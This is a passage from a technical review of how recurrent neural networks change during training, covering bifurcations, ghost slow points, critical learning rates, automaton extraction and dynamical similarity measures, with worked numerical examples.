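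Both theorems concern the size of the gradient, not whether the loss will go up or down. A large gradient can suddenly improve the network or move the weights far from a good solution. The first theorem doesn't apply directly to tanh networks, because their state can't grow to infinity. But the saddle-node example shows that the derivative can still diverge in these networks, because 1 − λ still goes to zero.

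### An exact search for fixed points and cycles

To test the connection in trained networks, Eisenmann and colleagues needed to locate bifurcations precisely. Minimising q finds fixed points only approximately, and it doesn't find cycles. Their algorithm, SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed Points), exploits the linear regions instead:

1. Guess which region contains each point of the cycle. A fixed point counts as a cycle of length one.
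2. Solve the linear equations for a cycle in those regions.
3. Accept the solution if every point lies in the region guessed for it. Otherwise, use the regions where the points actually landed as the next guess.

Suppose a unit multiplies its state by 0.5 if the state is positive and by 0.8 if it is negative, then adds 1. To find the fixed point, we first guess that it is negative and solve z = 0.8z + 1. The solution, z = 5, is positive, which contradicts the guess. So we next try the positive region, where solving z = 0.5z + 1 gives the true fixed point, z = 2.

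An exhaustive search for cycles of length k would have to check about 2^(Mk) combinations of regions. In two-unit networks, the number of combinations SCYFI tried grew only about linearly with k. Nobody has fully explained this efficiency, and the stronger guarantees on its speed hold only under special conditions. The solutions SCYFI returns are exact, but a search of limited length can miss some.

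In a small example, Eisenmann and colleagues trained only two parameters of a network to reproduce a cycle of 16 states. They mapped the gradient's size across combinations of the two parameters and added the bifurcation curves that SCYFI had found. The curves lay along the cliffs in the loss. When a training run crossed a curve, the loss jumped and the gradient suddenly grew.

Another network, with 272 parameters, was trained on voltage recordings from a rodent's cortical neuron. It has 2^20 regions, about a million, and after training it reproduced the neuron's spikes with a stable cycle of 39 states. SCYFI traced one of several jumps in the loss to a degenerate transcritical bifurcation. Just before the bifurcation, the simulated voltage looked much like the recording. At the bifurcation, the state diverged towards minus infinity and the network lost what it had learned. These examples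 show that bifurcations can cause sudden changes in the loss, but they are too few to show what share of sudden changes bifurcations cause.

### From weight changes to trajectory changes

The size of the gradient doesn't show which parts of a task will benefit from it. For that, one has to know how a change in the weights alters the trajectories. Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, split one small step of gradient descent into three linear operations:

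change in trajectories = −P K P\* (error)

The operation P\* carries the errors backwards through each sequence. K turns the result into a weight update and then into the change this update makes to the network's rule at every moment. P carries those changes forwards, so a change early in a sequence also alters later states.

Of the three, only K mixes information from different trials. In a simple recurrent network, it compares two moments by adding the dot product of their inputs to the dot product of their unit activities. If two moments have similar inputs and activity, a correction at one also changes what the network does at the other, whether or not that helps.

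Hazelden and colleagues trained 500 networks on the MemoryPro task, starting from weights of different sizes. P acted along many directions, but K acted along few. Even in networks with the largest starting weights, K acted along about seven, although the activity of one network with fairly large weights spanned about 40 before training. K therefore limits training to a small set of changes, which may help explain why trained networks have low-dimensional dynamics.

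Near a bifurcation, the set can become even smaller. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, describe the dynamics there with one number μ, which measures how far the weights are from the bifurcation, and a motion α along a direction v in state space. A small change in the weights then alters the trajectories by approximately

(change in μ) × (dα/dμ) × v.

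The factor dα/dμ is large because the effects of a change accumulate. If each step multiplies the existing effect by λ and adds 1, the total approaches 2 for λ = 0.5 and 10 for λ = 0.9. For λ = 1, it reaches 100 after 100 steps and keeps growing. Near a bifurcation, one direction has an eigenvalue close to 1 in size while the others don't, so the effect along that direction can be much larger than along the others.

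Hazelden and Shea-Brown consider the five standard bifurcations of a fixed point that occur as a single parameter varies. In four of them, a single direction comes to dominate. The fifth, the *Neimark–Sacker bifurcation*, needs two directions because a loop forms around the fixed point as its stability changes. The approximation error shrinks as dα/dμ grows, provided the trajectories stay near the bifurcation and the remaining effects stay bounded.

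They checked this in tanh networks of 32 units, each built to contain one of the five bifurcations. As the weights approached the bifurcation, the number of important directions fell towards one or two, as predicted, and the approximation error dropped sharply. Because they built the bifurcations in, the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often ordinary training meets these conditions.

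### One subtask improves and another worsens

When every correction has to go through one direction, subtasks can get in one another's way. Let a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly the losses of two subtasks, L₁ and L₂, depend on motion along that direction. Close to the bifurcation, the losses change at rates of about

−c a₁(a₁ + a₂) and −c a₂(a₁ + a₂)

where c is positive and the same for both. If a₁ = 3 and a₂ = −1, the first loss falls at a rate of 6c while the second rises at a rate of 2c. The total loss still falls, at a rate of 4c, so gradient descent is working correctly even though the network is getting worse at the second subtask. If a₂ were 0, the second subtask would neither gain nor lose. Hazelden and Shea-Brown call this effect "tunnel vision".

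They tested the prediction on a task where starting states on either side had to lead to one of two fixed points, and starting states in the middle had to lead to a repeating orbit. The network learned the fixed points abruptly after about 8,800 training steps. The loss for the orbit rose at the same moment and stayed high for much longer. The network eventually learned both, so the delay wasn't simply due to a lack of capacity.

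The formula correctly predicted the direction of most of the main changes in the two losses. It also made a few large errors, which Hazelden and Shea-Brown attribute to moments when other directions still mattered. The theory assumes an isolated bifurcation and applies only near it. It can therefore explain why the orbit's loss rose when the fixed points appeared, but it can't explain on its own why learning the orbit then took so long.

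They also examined a network trained on 15 tasks like those of Driscoll and colleagues. They kept the weights fixed and gradually changed the input that distinguishes the response period from the memory period. At each setting, they measured how strongly small weight changes would alter the trajectories. In MemoryPro, this sensitivity peaked over the same range of inputs where the fixed points changed from a single stable point to a ring that stores the direction. Sensitivity also peaked in the other tasks, but at different input values. This supports the idea that the link between changing fixed points and high sensitivity also holds in a larger network. But the bifurcations came from changing the input, not from training, so the experiment doesn't show a sudden change in learning.

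Hazelden and Shea-Brown also caution that high sensitivity along one direction doesn't prove there is a bifurcation. A region where the state merely moves slowly can produce the same pattern.

### Learning to wait without a bifurcation

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, show how slow movement alone can lead to abrupt learning. They call a slow point a ghost if it draws trajectories in from every direction except the one along which the state eventually slips past. Near a ghost, only the position κ along this direction matters. The speed is lowest at κ = 0, so its first derivative there is zero, and the leading terms are a constant and a square. With suitable units, this gives

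dκ/dt = r + κ².

When r is negative, there are two fixed points, at √(−r) and −√(−r). They merge at r = 0 and vanish when r is positive, leaving the ghost. To find how long the state takes to pass it, rewrite the equation as dt = dκ/(r + κ²) and integrate from κ = 0:

t = (1/√r) arctan(κ/√r).

The arctangent can't exceed π/2, so the state escapes by time π/(2√r), which is about 16 time units for r = 0.01 and 157 for r = 0.0001. Adjusting r can therefore give the network almost any delay without a fixed point to hold the state.

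The equation works well even for the one-unit network with w = 1.5 and a constant input of 0.22. Its slow point has r ≈ 0.0072. The network took 32 steps to climb from −0.86 past zero, and integrating the equation over the same distance gives 31.

Dinc and colleagues train r on a simple task. The output must be 0 until time T and 1 from T to 2T, and it switches from 0 to 1 when the state escapes. The loss is the amount of time for which the output is wrong:

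L(r) = |T − π/(2√r)|

as long as the state escapes before 2T. The best value is r\* = π²/(4T²), which is about 0.00025 for T = 100.

Suppose training starts at 10r\*, where the state escapes much too early. The gradient is π/(4r^(3/2)), about 32 times smaller there than it is just above r\*. Integrating it for T = 100 and a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰ gives the following progress:

| Updates | r as a multiple of r\* | Loss |
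|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 68 |
| 768 | 7.6 | 64 |
| 1,382 | 4.0 | 50 |
| 1,520 | 1.8 | 25 |
| 1,535 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the reduction in the loss comes in the last tenth of training, and half comes in about the last 2 per cent. In a simulation with these settings, Dinc and colleagues also saw the loss drop abruptly around update 1,500. The value of r stayed positive throughout, so the system never crossed a bifurcation.

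A rank-one network of 100 units showed the same pattern. Its loss dropped sharply when a ghost formed, yet a search after every epoch (a pass of training) found exactly one fixed point. The one-variable model doesn't explain how a network forms a ghost, because it assumes the slow point already exists and only its speed has to change.

### Steps that are too large

The gradient that makes the ghost model learn quickly can also make it fail. Just above the best value, r\*, the gradient is 2T³/π², and just below r\* it has the same size but the opposite sign. The updates therefore don't shrink as r approaches r\*, and r jumps back and forth across it.

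If an update takes r below r\*/4, the state no longer escapes before 2T, so the output is 0 for the whole trial. A small change in r doesn't change the output, so the gradient is exactly zero and training stops. Dinc and colleagues call this region a *no-learning zone*. It begins while r is still positive, so the model can get stuck without crossing the saddle-node bifurcation.

A step from r\* into the no-learning zone has to cover three-quarters of r\*. Setting the learning rate times the gradient equal to this distance gives the critical learning rate

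α\* = 3π⁴/(32T⁵).

For T = 100 it is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Doubling the delay makes it 32 times smaller, or 16 times smaller if the loss is averaged over the trial instead of summed. It therefore scales with the delay to the power −5 or −4, and both exponents appear in the range that Kurtkaya and colleagues gave for slow points. Longer delays need much smaller steps even in a model with only one parameter.

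A no-learning zone differs from an ordinary vanishing gradient because the state remains very sensitive to r. In the model, any small change in r changes the state at time t by at least t times as much, or at least 200 times as much at t = 200. The gradient is zero because the output stays at 0 until the state crosses a threshold. A smoother output would leave a small gradient, so the complete flatness is a feature of the idealised model.

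Larger networks get stuck in a similar way. In one experiment by Dinc and colleagues, 74 of 100 rank-one networks learned the delay task at some point, but 48 of the 100 were in a no-learning zone after 6,000 epochs. Networks without a limit on their rank tolerated learning rates almost 100 times higher on this task, but they could also get stuck. In one stuck network, most units were outside the flat part of the tanh function, so saturated units were not the main cause.

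The exact power law is less certain than the existence of a critical learning rate because it relies on a single trainable parameter, a sharp threshold and plain gradient descent. The one-variable model also keeps the curvature around the ghost fixed, whereas the rank-one network eventually stopped oscillating and reduced its loss further by changing that curvature.

### What would tell the explanations apart

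These theories agree that gradients become large when some direction in state space has an eigenvalue near 1. They differ on whether the network has to cross a bifurcation, and on what else should happen:

| Account | Does it need a bifurcation? | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenmann and colleagues | Yes | Gradients explode or vanish at particular bifurcations |
| Hazelden and Shea-Brown | The weights must be near one, but need not cross it | One or two directions dominate, and subtasks that pull the other way get worse |
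| Dinc and colleagues | No | The loss drops as a ghost's delay approaches the right length, and the largest usable learning rate falls steeply with the delay |

Like the ghost model, the linear network of Bordelon and colleagues can abruptly develop a longer memory without any change in its fixed points.

A bifurcation isn't sufficient for a sudden change either. When w rises from 0.99 to 1.01 in the one-unit network without input, the number of attractors goes from one to two. But if the unit starts at 0.8, its state after 20 steps is 0.23 with w = 0.99 and only slightly higher, 0.28, with w = 1.01. After thousands of steps, the state would be practically 0 with the smaller weight and 0.17 with the larger one. Whether a bifurcation affects the loss therefore depends on how long the sequences are and on whether trajectories pass near the points that change.

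Finding a new attractor after a sudden improvement is weak evidence that the attractor caused it, because the slowdown begins before the bifurcation and the gradient may already have grown by then. Stronger evidence would need closely spaced checkpoints showing that the loss changes when the fixed points do, and that the task's trajectories use the new fixed points. Separate loss curves for each subtask would also help, because interference might not show up in the total loss.

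Both kinds of change can occur in the same training run. Dinc and colleagues trained a rank-two network to respond to one of two cues after a delay. At the first sharp drop in the loss, a bifurcation created two attractors, one for each response, so the network could distinguish the cues but answered too early. At the second drop, two ghosts formed and delayed the responses.

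## Following networks through training

A new attractor can cause a sudden improvement only if it appears before the improvement or at the same time. Researchers check the order by saving checkpoints during training, running the same analysis on each one, and comparing the results with the loss curve.

Researchers have to align the training curves of different networks before averaging them. Suppose 100 networks each jump from zero to full accuracy within one epoch, but at times spread evenly between epochs 500 and 1,500. Their average accuracy rises in a straight line for 1,000 epochs, hiding that each network learned suddenly. Researchers therefore shift each network's training time so that its jump falls at zero. This guarantees a jump in average accuracy at zero but not in other measures, so if the number of fixed points also jumps there, that is a real finding.

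Checkpoints that are too far apart can't show whether a network's dynamics changed before or after its performance improved. For example, if the dynamics change over five epochs and the checkpoints are 100 epochs apart, the change and the improvement will look simultaneous.

### A visible change and a hidden one

*Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues, 2025) followed networks as they learned *delayed addition*. In this task, the network receives two inputs at each of 40 steps. The first is a random number between 0 and 1. The second is zero except for two pulses, each marking one of the numbers. At the end, the network must output the sum of the two marked numbers. Both pulses come in the first half of the trial, so the network has to hold the sum for at least 20 steps. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.04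 of the true sum.

In one network of 40 units, accuracy hardly improved for 120 epochs and then rose abruptly. Haputhanthri and colleagues call the period before the rise the *search phase* and the rest of training the *comprehension phase*. These names are only labels, since the training procedure is the same in both phases.

At each checkpoint, they took 500 states that the network had visited and used each as a starting point for minimising the speed of the state, much as Sussillo and Barak did. Around epoch 120, the slow points moved into a new arrangement within a few epochs, and the remaining 380 epochs only refined it. They report that the rearrangement came before the rise in accuracy, but in this network the gap was a few epochs at most.

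A second network took about 2,500 epochs to leave the search phase. Around epoch 800, its loss spiked briefly and returned to its old level, but the weights moved abruptly to new values and stayed there, and the slow points gained a second arm. The weights then changed little until near epoch 2,500, when the slow points spread into a sheet and, this time, the accuracy rose.

Haputhanthri and colleagues call such events *geometric restructuring*, a term that covers any abrupt rearrangement of the slow points, with or without a bifurcation. They trained 20 networks in the same way, and 19 learned the task. In these 19, the singular values of the weights and of their updates differed significantly between the time of the jump and a period 400 epochs later. They checked the slow points of these networks only by eye and don't show the plots, so the evidence for a hidden step is mainly one detailed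 example.

Haputhanthri and colleagues plotted every checkpoint along the same three directions, which they chose from the finished network's activity. This makes the checkpoints comparable, but it hides any early structure that lies along other directions. Slow points that seem to spread out suddenly might partly be rotating into the plotted directions. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the weights also change abruptly.

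### Flatness and fixed points in 97 networks

A numerical search can't always distinguish a slow point from a fixed point, so Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained 100 rank-one networks on delayed addition. The recurrent activity of such a network reduces to a single number, κ, which here was also the output. They could therefore calculate how fast κ changes at every value directly from the weights, and distinguish fixed points from an approximate line attractor, where the speed is only close to zero.

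The difference between the two hardly matters for this task, because a sum held for 20 steps can drift by 0.002 per step and still end up within 0.04 of the right answer.

Of the 100 networks, 97 learned the task. Haputhanthri and colleagues gave each checkpoint a *flatness score*, the total length of the stretches of κ where the speed and its slope were both below 0.2 in absolute value. Flatness jumped at the end of the search phase and then kept growing with accuracy. The rank correlation between flatness and accuracy averaged 0.87, where 1 would mean they always rise together.

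The number of fixed points was harder to interpret. The mean jumped at the end of the search phase, so some networks gained fixed points. But the median had no clear relation to accuracy, and at least half of the networks had only one fixed point at the end of training. About a fifth had only one throughout the growth of the flat region and afterwards, so they learned without a bifurcation. These figures imply that at least three networks in ten gained extra fixed points and later lost them, which could not have been seen by examining only the finished networks.

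Haputhanthri and colleagues counted fixed points by calculating the speed at 100 values of κ between −3 and 3 and counting how often its sign changed. These values are about 0.06 apart, so the method can miss two fixed points that are closer together than that. Such pairs are especially likely where the speed is almost zero over a wide range of κ, because a tiny change in the weights can create or remove them there. The true share of networks without a bifurcation may therefore be less than a fifth, but by the calculation above, a missed pair would make almost no difference to the answers.

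The correlation with flatness is also not very surprising. A network that stores a sum in one number, and has to hold any value between 0 and 2 for an unpredictable time, can hardly succeed unless its state moves slowly over that whole range. The flatness score mostly confirms how these networks solve the task, and doesn't explain why the flat region starts to grow when it does.

### What remains of the claim about bifurcations

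In their earlier experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues compared an ordinary LSTM, a *stable LSTM* and an *orthogonal* network. They adjusted the stable LSTM's weights after every update so that any two states always move closer together under the same input, which leaves it with a single fixed point and rules out bifurcations. In the orthogonal network, all eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix have size 1.

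In one task, each network read a long sequence in which only two symbols mattered, and then had to report which two they were and in what order. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25.

| Sequence length | LSTM | Stable LSTM | Orthogonal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.999 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.995 |
| 500 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.970 |

The ordinary LSTM went through bifurcations and gained fixed points as it learned. Ribeiro and colleagues think these changes helped, because the stable LSTM failed on sequences of length 200 and the ordinary one didn't. But the orthogonal network did best on long sequences without going through any bifurcations. Training only moved its cloud of fixed points around.

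They also trained the networks to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. Under some constant inputs, the LSTM went through bifurcations that led to cycles or chaos, yet its performance on held-out text improved smoothly. This is probably because a network reading an article never receives the same word hundreds of times in a row.

Their conclusion that bifurcations and jumps in performance were unrelated is one sentence about their own examples, without a statistical test. Their method also shows only where the state ends up under a constant input, so it can't detect changes in saddles or ghosts. As evidence that the two are generally unrelated, this is weak. Single cases are still enough to test the stronger versions of the claim:

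| Case | Bifurcation during training? | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Network of Eisenmann and colleagues trained on a neuron's voltage | Yes | Suddenly worse |
| Rank-two network of Dinc and colleagues, first drop in loss | Yes | Suddenly better |
| About a fifth of the rank-one networks of Haputhanthri and colleagues | None found | Suddenly better |
| LSTM language model of Ribeiro and colleagues | Yes, under some constant inputs | Smoothly better |

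The last two rows confirm that sudden gains and bifurcations can each occur without the other in trained networks, as the simpler models suggested. Still, some bifurcations do cause sudden gains or losses in performance, and they are most likely to matter when a task requires several distinct, lasting answers, as a flip-flop does. Delayed addition instead requires a graded value, which a network can store by making its state change slowly. Nobody has a good estimate of how often sudden gains in ordinary training involve a bifurcation.

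### From a tree to a finite automaton

For tasks with discrete symbols, researchers can also extract a *finite automaton* from checkpoints, which is a fixed set of states with a rule for which state follows each symbol. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied how one develops by training networks on *streaming parity*. The network reads zeros and ones and must report whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. An automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can do this for sequences of any length by switching states only when it reads a one.

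At each epoch, they extracted an automaton from the network:

1. Run the network on every training sequence and record the hidden state after each one.
2. Treat two hidden states as the same state if they are less than a small distance apart (1 per cent of the standard deviation of the hidden states).
3. For each state and each symbol, record which state comes next.
4. Label each state with the network's output there.

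Step 2 makes sense because once two sequences lead to the same hidden state, the network responds identically to the same later inputs.

If every sequence of up to two symbols has its own state, the automaton is a tree with seven states: the start, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The tree gives the right answers for these sequences but has no rule for a third symbol. If 00 and 11 then merge with 0, and 01 and 10 merge with 1, every symbol leads to an existing state, so the automaton can process sequences of any length. Three states remain, although two would be enough, because the start and 0 both represent an even number of 1s.

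The main network had 100 ReLU units and was trained on all 2,046 sequences of up to ten symbols. At first, its small random weights gave it only a few distinguishable states, with arbitrary outputs. The automaton then grew into a complete tree, which is a lookup table with one entry per sequence. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged to make the automaton finite, the error on sequences longer than ten symbols fell at every length at the same time. The network was accurate on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. Its final automaton had many redundant states, but a standard procedure reduced it to the two-state version.

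The automaton doesn't fully explain this success. Merged states can still differ by up to 1 per cent of the standard deviation, and such a difference could grow large over 10,000 steps. The network must therefore also shrink small differences, as happens near an attractor.

Comparing the mergers only with the training loss would not have shown that they mattered, because the network already answered every training sequence correctly. To detect this kind of change, researchers also need to test each checkpoint on inputs outside the training set.

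### When two states merge

Training never directly rewards the network for having fewer states. Van Rossem and Saxe argue that states merge because nearby states produce similar outputs. Suppose two sequences have the same correct answer, and the network gets only one of them right. Moving the hidden state for the sequence it gets wrong towards the other hidden state also moves the output towards the right answer, so gradient descent can reduce the error by bringing the two states together.

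Their model follows two nearby hidden states and assumes that training can move both the states and the outputs freely. Let D be the initial squared distance between the states. Let N be the number of continuations, meaning the ways in which the training data extend both sequences, and S the average squared difference between the network's initial outputs on the same continuation. R is how fast the hidden states learn relative to the outputs. The squared distance after training is

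½A + √(¼A² + B)

where A = D − NRS/D, and B is NR times the average squared difference between the correct outputs. This is zero only if B is zero and A is not positive. So the two sequences must have the same correct answer for every continuation, and the states must start close enough together relative to the difference in their outputs.

With D = 1, S = 1 and NR = 4, A is −3. If the correct outputs always agree, B is 0 and the final distance is 0. If their average squared difference is 1, B is 4 and the final squared distance is −1.5 + 2.5 = 1, so the states stay apart.

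For networks with small starting weights, the condition on A becomes roughly

C < N G^(n−m)

where C is an unknown constant and G, which is below 1, is the factor by which each step initially shrinks distances. The shorter of the two sequences has length m, and the shortest continuation has length n, which can be zero. Suppose G = 0.1. Two sequences of length 2 have 511 continuations within the ten-symbol limit, counting the empty one, and the right-hand side is about 51,000. Two sequences of length 8 have only seven, but the right-hand side is 700 million. Longer sequences should therefore merge more easily, and short ones may never merge, which would explain the redundant states.

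Van Rossem and Saxe checked the condition on correct answers in 103,460 pairs of merged states, and every pair agreed on all future outputs. Nearly any cause of merging would have produced this result. Once the network fits its training data, two sequences with different answers must produce different outputs, so their hidden states can't be almost identical. Merged states must therefore come from sequences with the same answer, and in parity, two sequences that have the same answer now will have the same answer after any continuation.

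Other results support the theory better. Pairs merged only when both sequences were long enough. Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of training data and the size of the starting weights. All the networks fitted their training data, but accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped from chance (0.5) to 1.0 once there was enough data and the starting weights were small enough. The networks at chance had learned a tree, while those that reached 1.0 had learned a finite automaton. The training loss does not reveal this difference, which is an example of solution degeneracy.

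They also found that the average distance between hidden states increased throughout training. This rules out a simpler explanation for the mergers, that all the states were shrinking towards one point and so automatically fell within a fixed merging distance of one another.

In the first version of the model, two states that should merge only move closer, so it doesn't explain why the tree grows before the mergers begin. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore let the two states learn at different speeds. The network applies the same recurrent weights once for every symbol, so a small change in them should move the state of a longer sequence further. Two states heading in the same direction can then separate before they merge. As this predicts, merging pairs moved apart first more often when their sequences differed more in length.

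The results were similar for tanh units and for randomly generated tasks with up to seven automaton states. They were less clear for a *transformer*, the architecture behind most language models, trained on modular subtraction. Its hidden states didn't merge, but its attention patterns seemed to. These patterns determine how much each position draws on the others. The number of merged attention patterns depended heavily on the chosen merging distance.

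### Rewards and correct answers

The feedback a network receives can also change its dynamics. Supervised learning compares each output with the correct one, while in *reinforcement learning* the network tries out choices and receives only a reward. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, using a version of the context task, in which a network judges one noisy input while ignoring another.

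When the stimulus was extended after training, the supervised networks mostly settled at fixed points. The reinforcement-trained networks more often had *quasi-periodic* attractors, on which activity combines several rhythms and never exactly repeats. These attractors were most common when the evidence was weak. A wider spread of starting weights made them much more common after reinforcement learning but had little effect after supervised learning.

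Kononov and colleagues also followed the reinforcement-trained networks as they learned. Before training, the states for different stimuli lay close together in a single region. Partway through, they had spread along a surface according to the evidence, but the two attractors for the final choices hadn't yet fully separated. Accuracy rose above chance (0.5) at about the time the network became bistable and two groups of units appeared, one for each direction of evidence. In this case, the gain in accuracy came with a bifurcation, as one would expect when a network has to hold one of two choices.

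Kononov and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning discovers rich dynamics while supervised learning prunes them. Their comparison of finished networks supports a difference between the two methods, but it doesn't show that supervised learning removes dynamics that were there earlier. That would take checkpoints showing that supervised networks had quasi-periodic attractors early in training and lost them later, but they report how the dynamics develop only for reinforcement learning. The two training procedures also differ in more than the feedback, so it isn't clear which part of reinforcement learning produces the oscillations.

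McMahan and colleagues found that four learning rules led to much the same attractor topology at their standard noise level. Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with this one, because none of the four was this kind of reinforcement learning, and the task and units also differed.

### Measuring similarity while networks learn

Inspecting fixed points by eye isn't practical for thousands of checkpoints. *Dynamical similarity analysis*, or DSA, gives a single number for how differently two networks' states evolve. It works in four steps:

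1. Record the trajectories of both networks.
2. Join each state with several earlier ones into one long vector. With enough history, a linear rule can approximate nonlinear dynamics.
3. For each network, fit a matrix that predicts the next long vector from the current one. Call the two matrices A and B.
4. Rotate or reflect one network's coordinates to make its matrix as similar as possible to the other's, and measure the remaining difference.

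The dissimilarity is the smallest value of ‖A − QBQᵀ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q. Suppose the states of two networks go round the same circle, one by 10 degrees per step and the other by 20. The two shapes are identical, but the two matrices stay at least 0.25 apart, even without the earlier states in step 2, because no rotation or reflection can change the speed.

In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) tested DSA against Procrustes and centred kernel alignment, two measures that compare shapes. DSA did only slightly better on simulated chaotic trajectories with added noise. They then studied trained networks, using Driscoll and colleagues' finding that networks reuse dynamical motifs across tasks.

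The reference networks learned a task made up of three subtasks. Other networks were first trained on all, some or none of these subtasks. Guilhot and colleagues expected the networks with the most relevant training to have dynamics closest to the reference, and untrained networks to be the furthest away. Only dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) ranked the networks in this order, but it didn't distinguish finer degrees of overlap, such as sharing one subtask rather than two.

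They also compared networks during six periods of training, which gave 3,456 pairs. Pairs with more dissimilar dynamics according to DSA tended to differ more in accuracy, but the other two measures didn't show this pattern. DSA dissimilarity accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the accuracy gap. The reported p-value, around 10⁻⁴⁷, overstates the certainty of this relation because the same networks appear in many of the pairs.

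The test also relies on the assumption that networks with similar accuracy compute in similar ways, which Guilhot and colleagues think is reasonable for such simple tasks. But two networks can perform badly for different reasons, and the surveys of solution degeneracy found different mechanisms behind equal accuracy even on simple tasks. A good measure may therefore show only a weak relation between dynamics and accuracy.

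DSA gave a different result for Mamba, a newer recurrent design known as a state space model. After ordinary training, its recurrent dynamics looked much like those of an untrained network, although it learned the task faster than the other networks. Guilhot and colleagues, who call this analysis exploratory, suggest that Mamba's dynamics are varied enough from the start and that it learns mainly in the layers that read them out, which resembles lazy learning. If they are right, tracking the recurrent state across checkpoints would not show most of what such a network learns.

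### Timing and cause

A trained parity network contains no trace of the tree that came before its automaton. Similarly, the final slow points of the second delayed-addition network don't show that they began to rearrange about 1,700 epochs before its accuracy rose. Only checkpoints saved during training can reveal these stages. It is harder to tell from checkpoints whether a stage was necessary. The later improvement may have depended on the spike at epoch 800, or the network may have been able to learn without it.

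Haputhanthri and colleagues offer one piece of evidence about why the search phase lasts so long. For each update, they measured the angle between the change in the weights and the straight line to the network's final weights. They found that updates pointed more directly at the final weights after the jump than before it, and they infer that gradient descent is good at refining a suitable arrangement of slow points but poor at creating one. However, any path that bends would give a similar result, because its early steps point away from the end. A network might also have reached a different solution more directly, and steps toward that solution would score poorly on this measure.

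At the time of the jump, more units also had activity that rose or fell steadily through a trial, and the flat region widened in the rank-one networks. Slow units might create the flat region, a flatter region might slow the units, or a change in the weights might do both. If these quantities rise together, even closely spaced checkpoints can't show which explanation is right. Testing them requires slowing the units deliberately and seeing whether the jump comes sooner. Haputhanthri and colleagues did this by adding a penalty on rapid changes in activity.

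## Changing the training to test the explanations

A structure that appears just before performance improves may cause the improvement or may only be a by-product of the real cause, and checkpoints alone can't show which. Changing the structure can show this, as long as nothing else that affects learning changes too.

If networks learn faster when researchers give them slow states, then slow states help learning, but ordinary training may still depend on something else. Removing slow states tests whether ordinary training depends on them.

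### Rewarding slow states

Haputhanthri and colleagues tried simpler ways of shortening the plateau in delayed addition before they slowed any units. Weight decay steadily shrinks all the weights, and changing its strength by orders of magnitude made little difference. Smaller training batches, which make the updates noisier, shortened the plateau. But randomly perturbing the weights just before the plateau was due to end didn't rearrange the slow points in the few networks they tried, so noise alone doesn't seem to be enough.

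They also built in a memory by hand, setting up a subset of units so that each initially kept its own previous activity and ignored the other units. These networks had no plateau. So in this task, networks probably spend most of the plateau learning to hold the numbers. A ready-made memory would not have removed the plateau if the slow part of learning were taking in the numbers or producing the sum.

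A hand-built memory gives the network a particular solution. The *temporal consistency regulariser* is less specific. It adds to the loss a penalty of

λ × (1/T) × the sum over steps and memory units of (x(t) − x(t−1))²

where T is the length of the trial, x is a unit's activity and λ sets the strength. The "memory units" are simply those that the researchers chose to penalise.

Suppose a memory unit has to store 0.4 and later add 0.3 to it, in a trial of 40 steps. If it jumps to 0.4, stays there and then jumps to 0.7, its penalty is (0.16 + 0.09)/40, or about 0.006 for λ = 1. If it falls back to 0 after each number, the penalty doubles. If it never responds, the penalty is zero. The regulariser therefore penalises holding a value less than dropping it, but it also penalises taking the value in.

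Haputhanthri and colleagues predicted that the penalty would shorten the plateau. They compared ten penalised networks, each with 40 units including 20 memory units, with ten networks trained without the penalty. More of the penalised networks got past the plateau within 500 epochs, and stronger penalties shortened it further. In the example they examined, the slow points still rearranged at the end of the plateau, so the penalty seems to have made the usual rearrangement happen earlier instead of replacing it. After the rearrangement, a stronger penalty often slowed learning, as one would expect, since the penalty also resists new inputs.

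The penalty helped most in networks with very large starting weights, which tend to be chaotic and are hard to train. These networks had 50 units and were trained to report which of two inputs contained more pulses. After 30,000 epochs, 14 of the 20 penalised networks had learned the task, but none of the 20 ordinary ones had. With standard starting weights, ordinary networks could learn it too, and the penalty only modestly sped up learning.

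In strongly connected networks, the temporal consistency penalty might help just by reducing the chaos, without any special role for slow states. To test this, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained another group of networks with weight decay. This also helped more networks learn, but it substantially shrank the singular values of the weight matrix. The temporal consistency penalty changed them less, so it doesn't work merely by shrinking the weights. It is still unknown whether it takes the networks out of chaos in some other way.

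The penalty also changes the feedback the network receives. In delayed addition, the task loss depends on the answer at the end, so its gradient has to travel back through many steps. The penalty compares neighbouring steps, so it provides an error signal throughout the trial. Some of the benefit could come from this extra signal. Penalising some other property of the activity at every step would be a useful control.

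In a separate experiment, Haputhanthri and colleagues removed the task. They gave a network a brief pulse, let it run on, and applied a local rule that adjusts each connection to oppose the current change in the receiving unit's activity. They repeated this with 25 different pulses. After as few as 12 rounds, the network had an attractor for each pulse and settled there whenever that pulse returned. The checkpoints had left open whether slow activity could produce attractors or only result from them. This experiment shows that slowing the activity is enough to create them, even without an error signal. But the rule differs from ordinary gradient descent, which may build attractors in another way.

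### Attractors before training

In 2021, Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether giving networks many attractors before training would help them learn. They had noticed that gated networks started to learn a memory task at about the time they gained additional attractors, which suggested that a shortage of attractors might have been holding the networks back.

To count attractors, they took states that a network had visited on a batch of sequences, ran the network on from each one with the input held constant, and counted the different end points. Their score is this count divided by the number of starting states. With 200 starting states, the score is 1/200 if they all end in the same place and 1 if they all end in different places. Before training on the task begins, their *warmup* procedure takes about 100 gradient steps to push a smooth version of this score towards 0.95.

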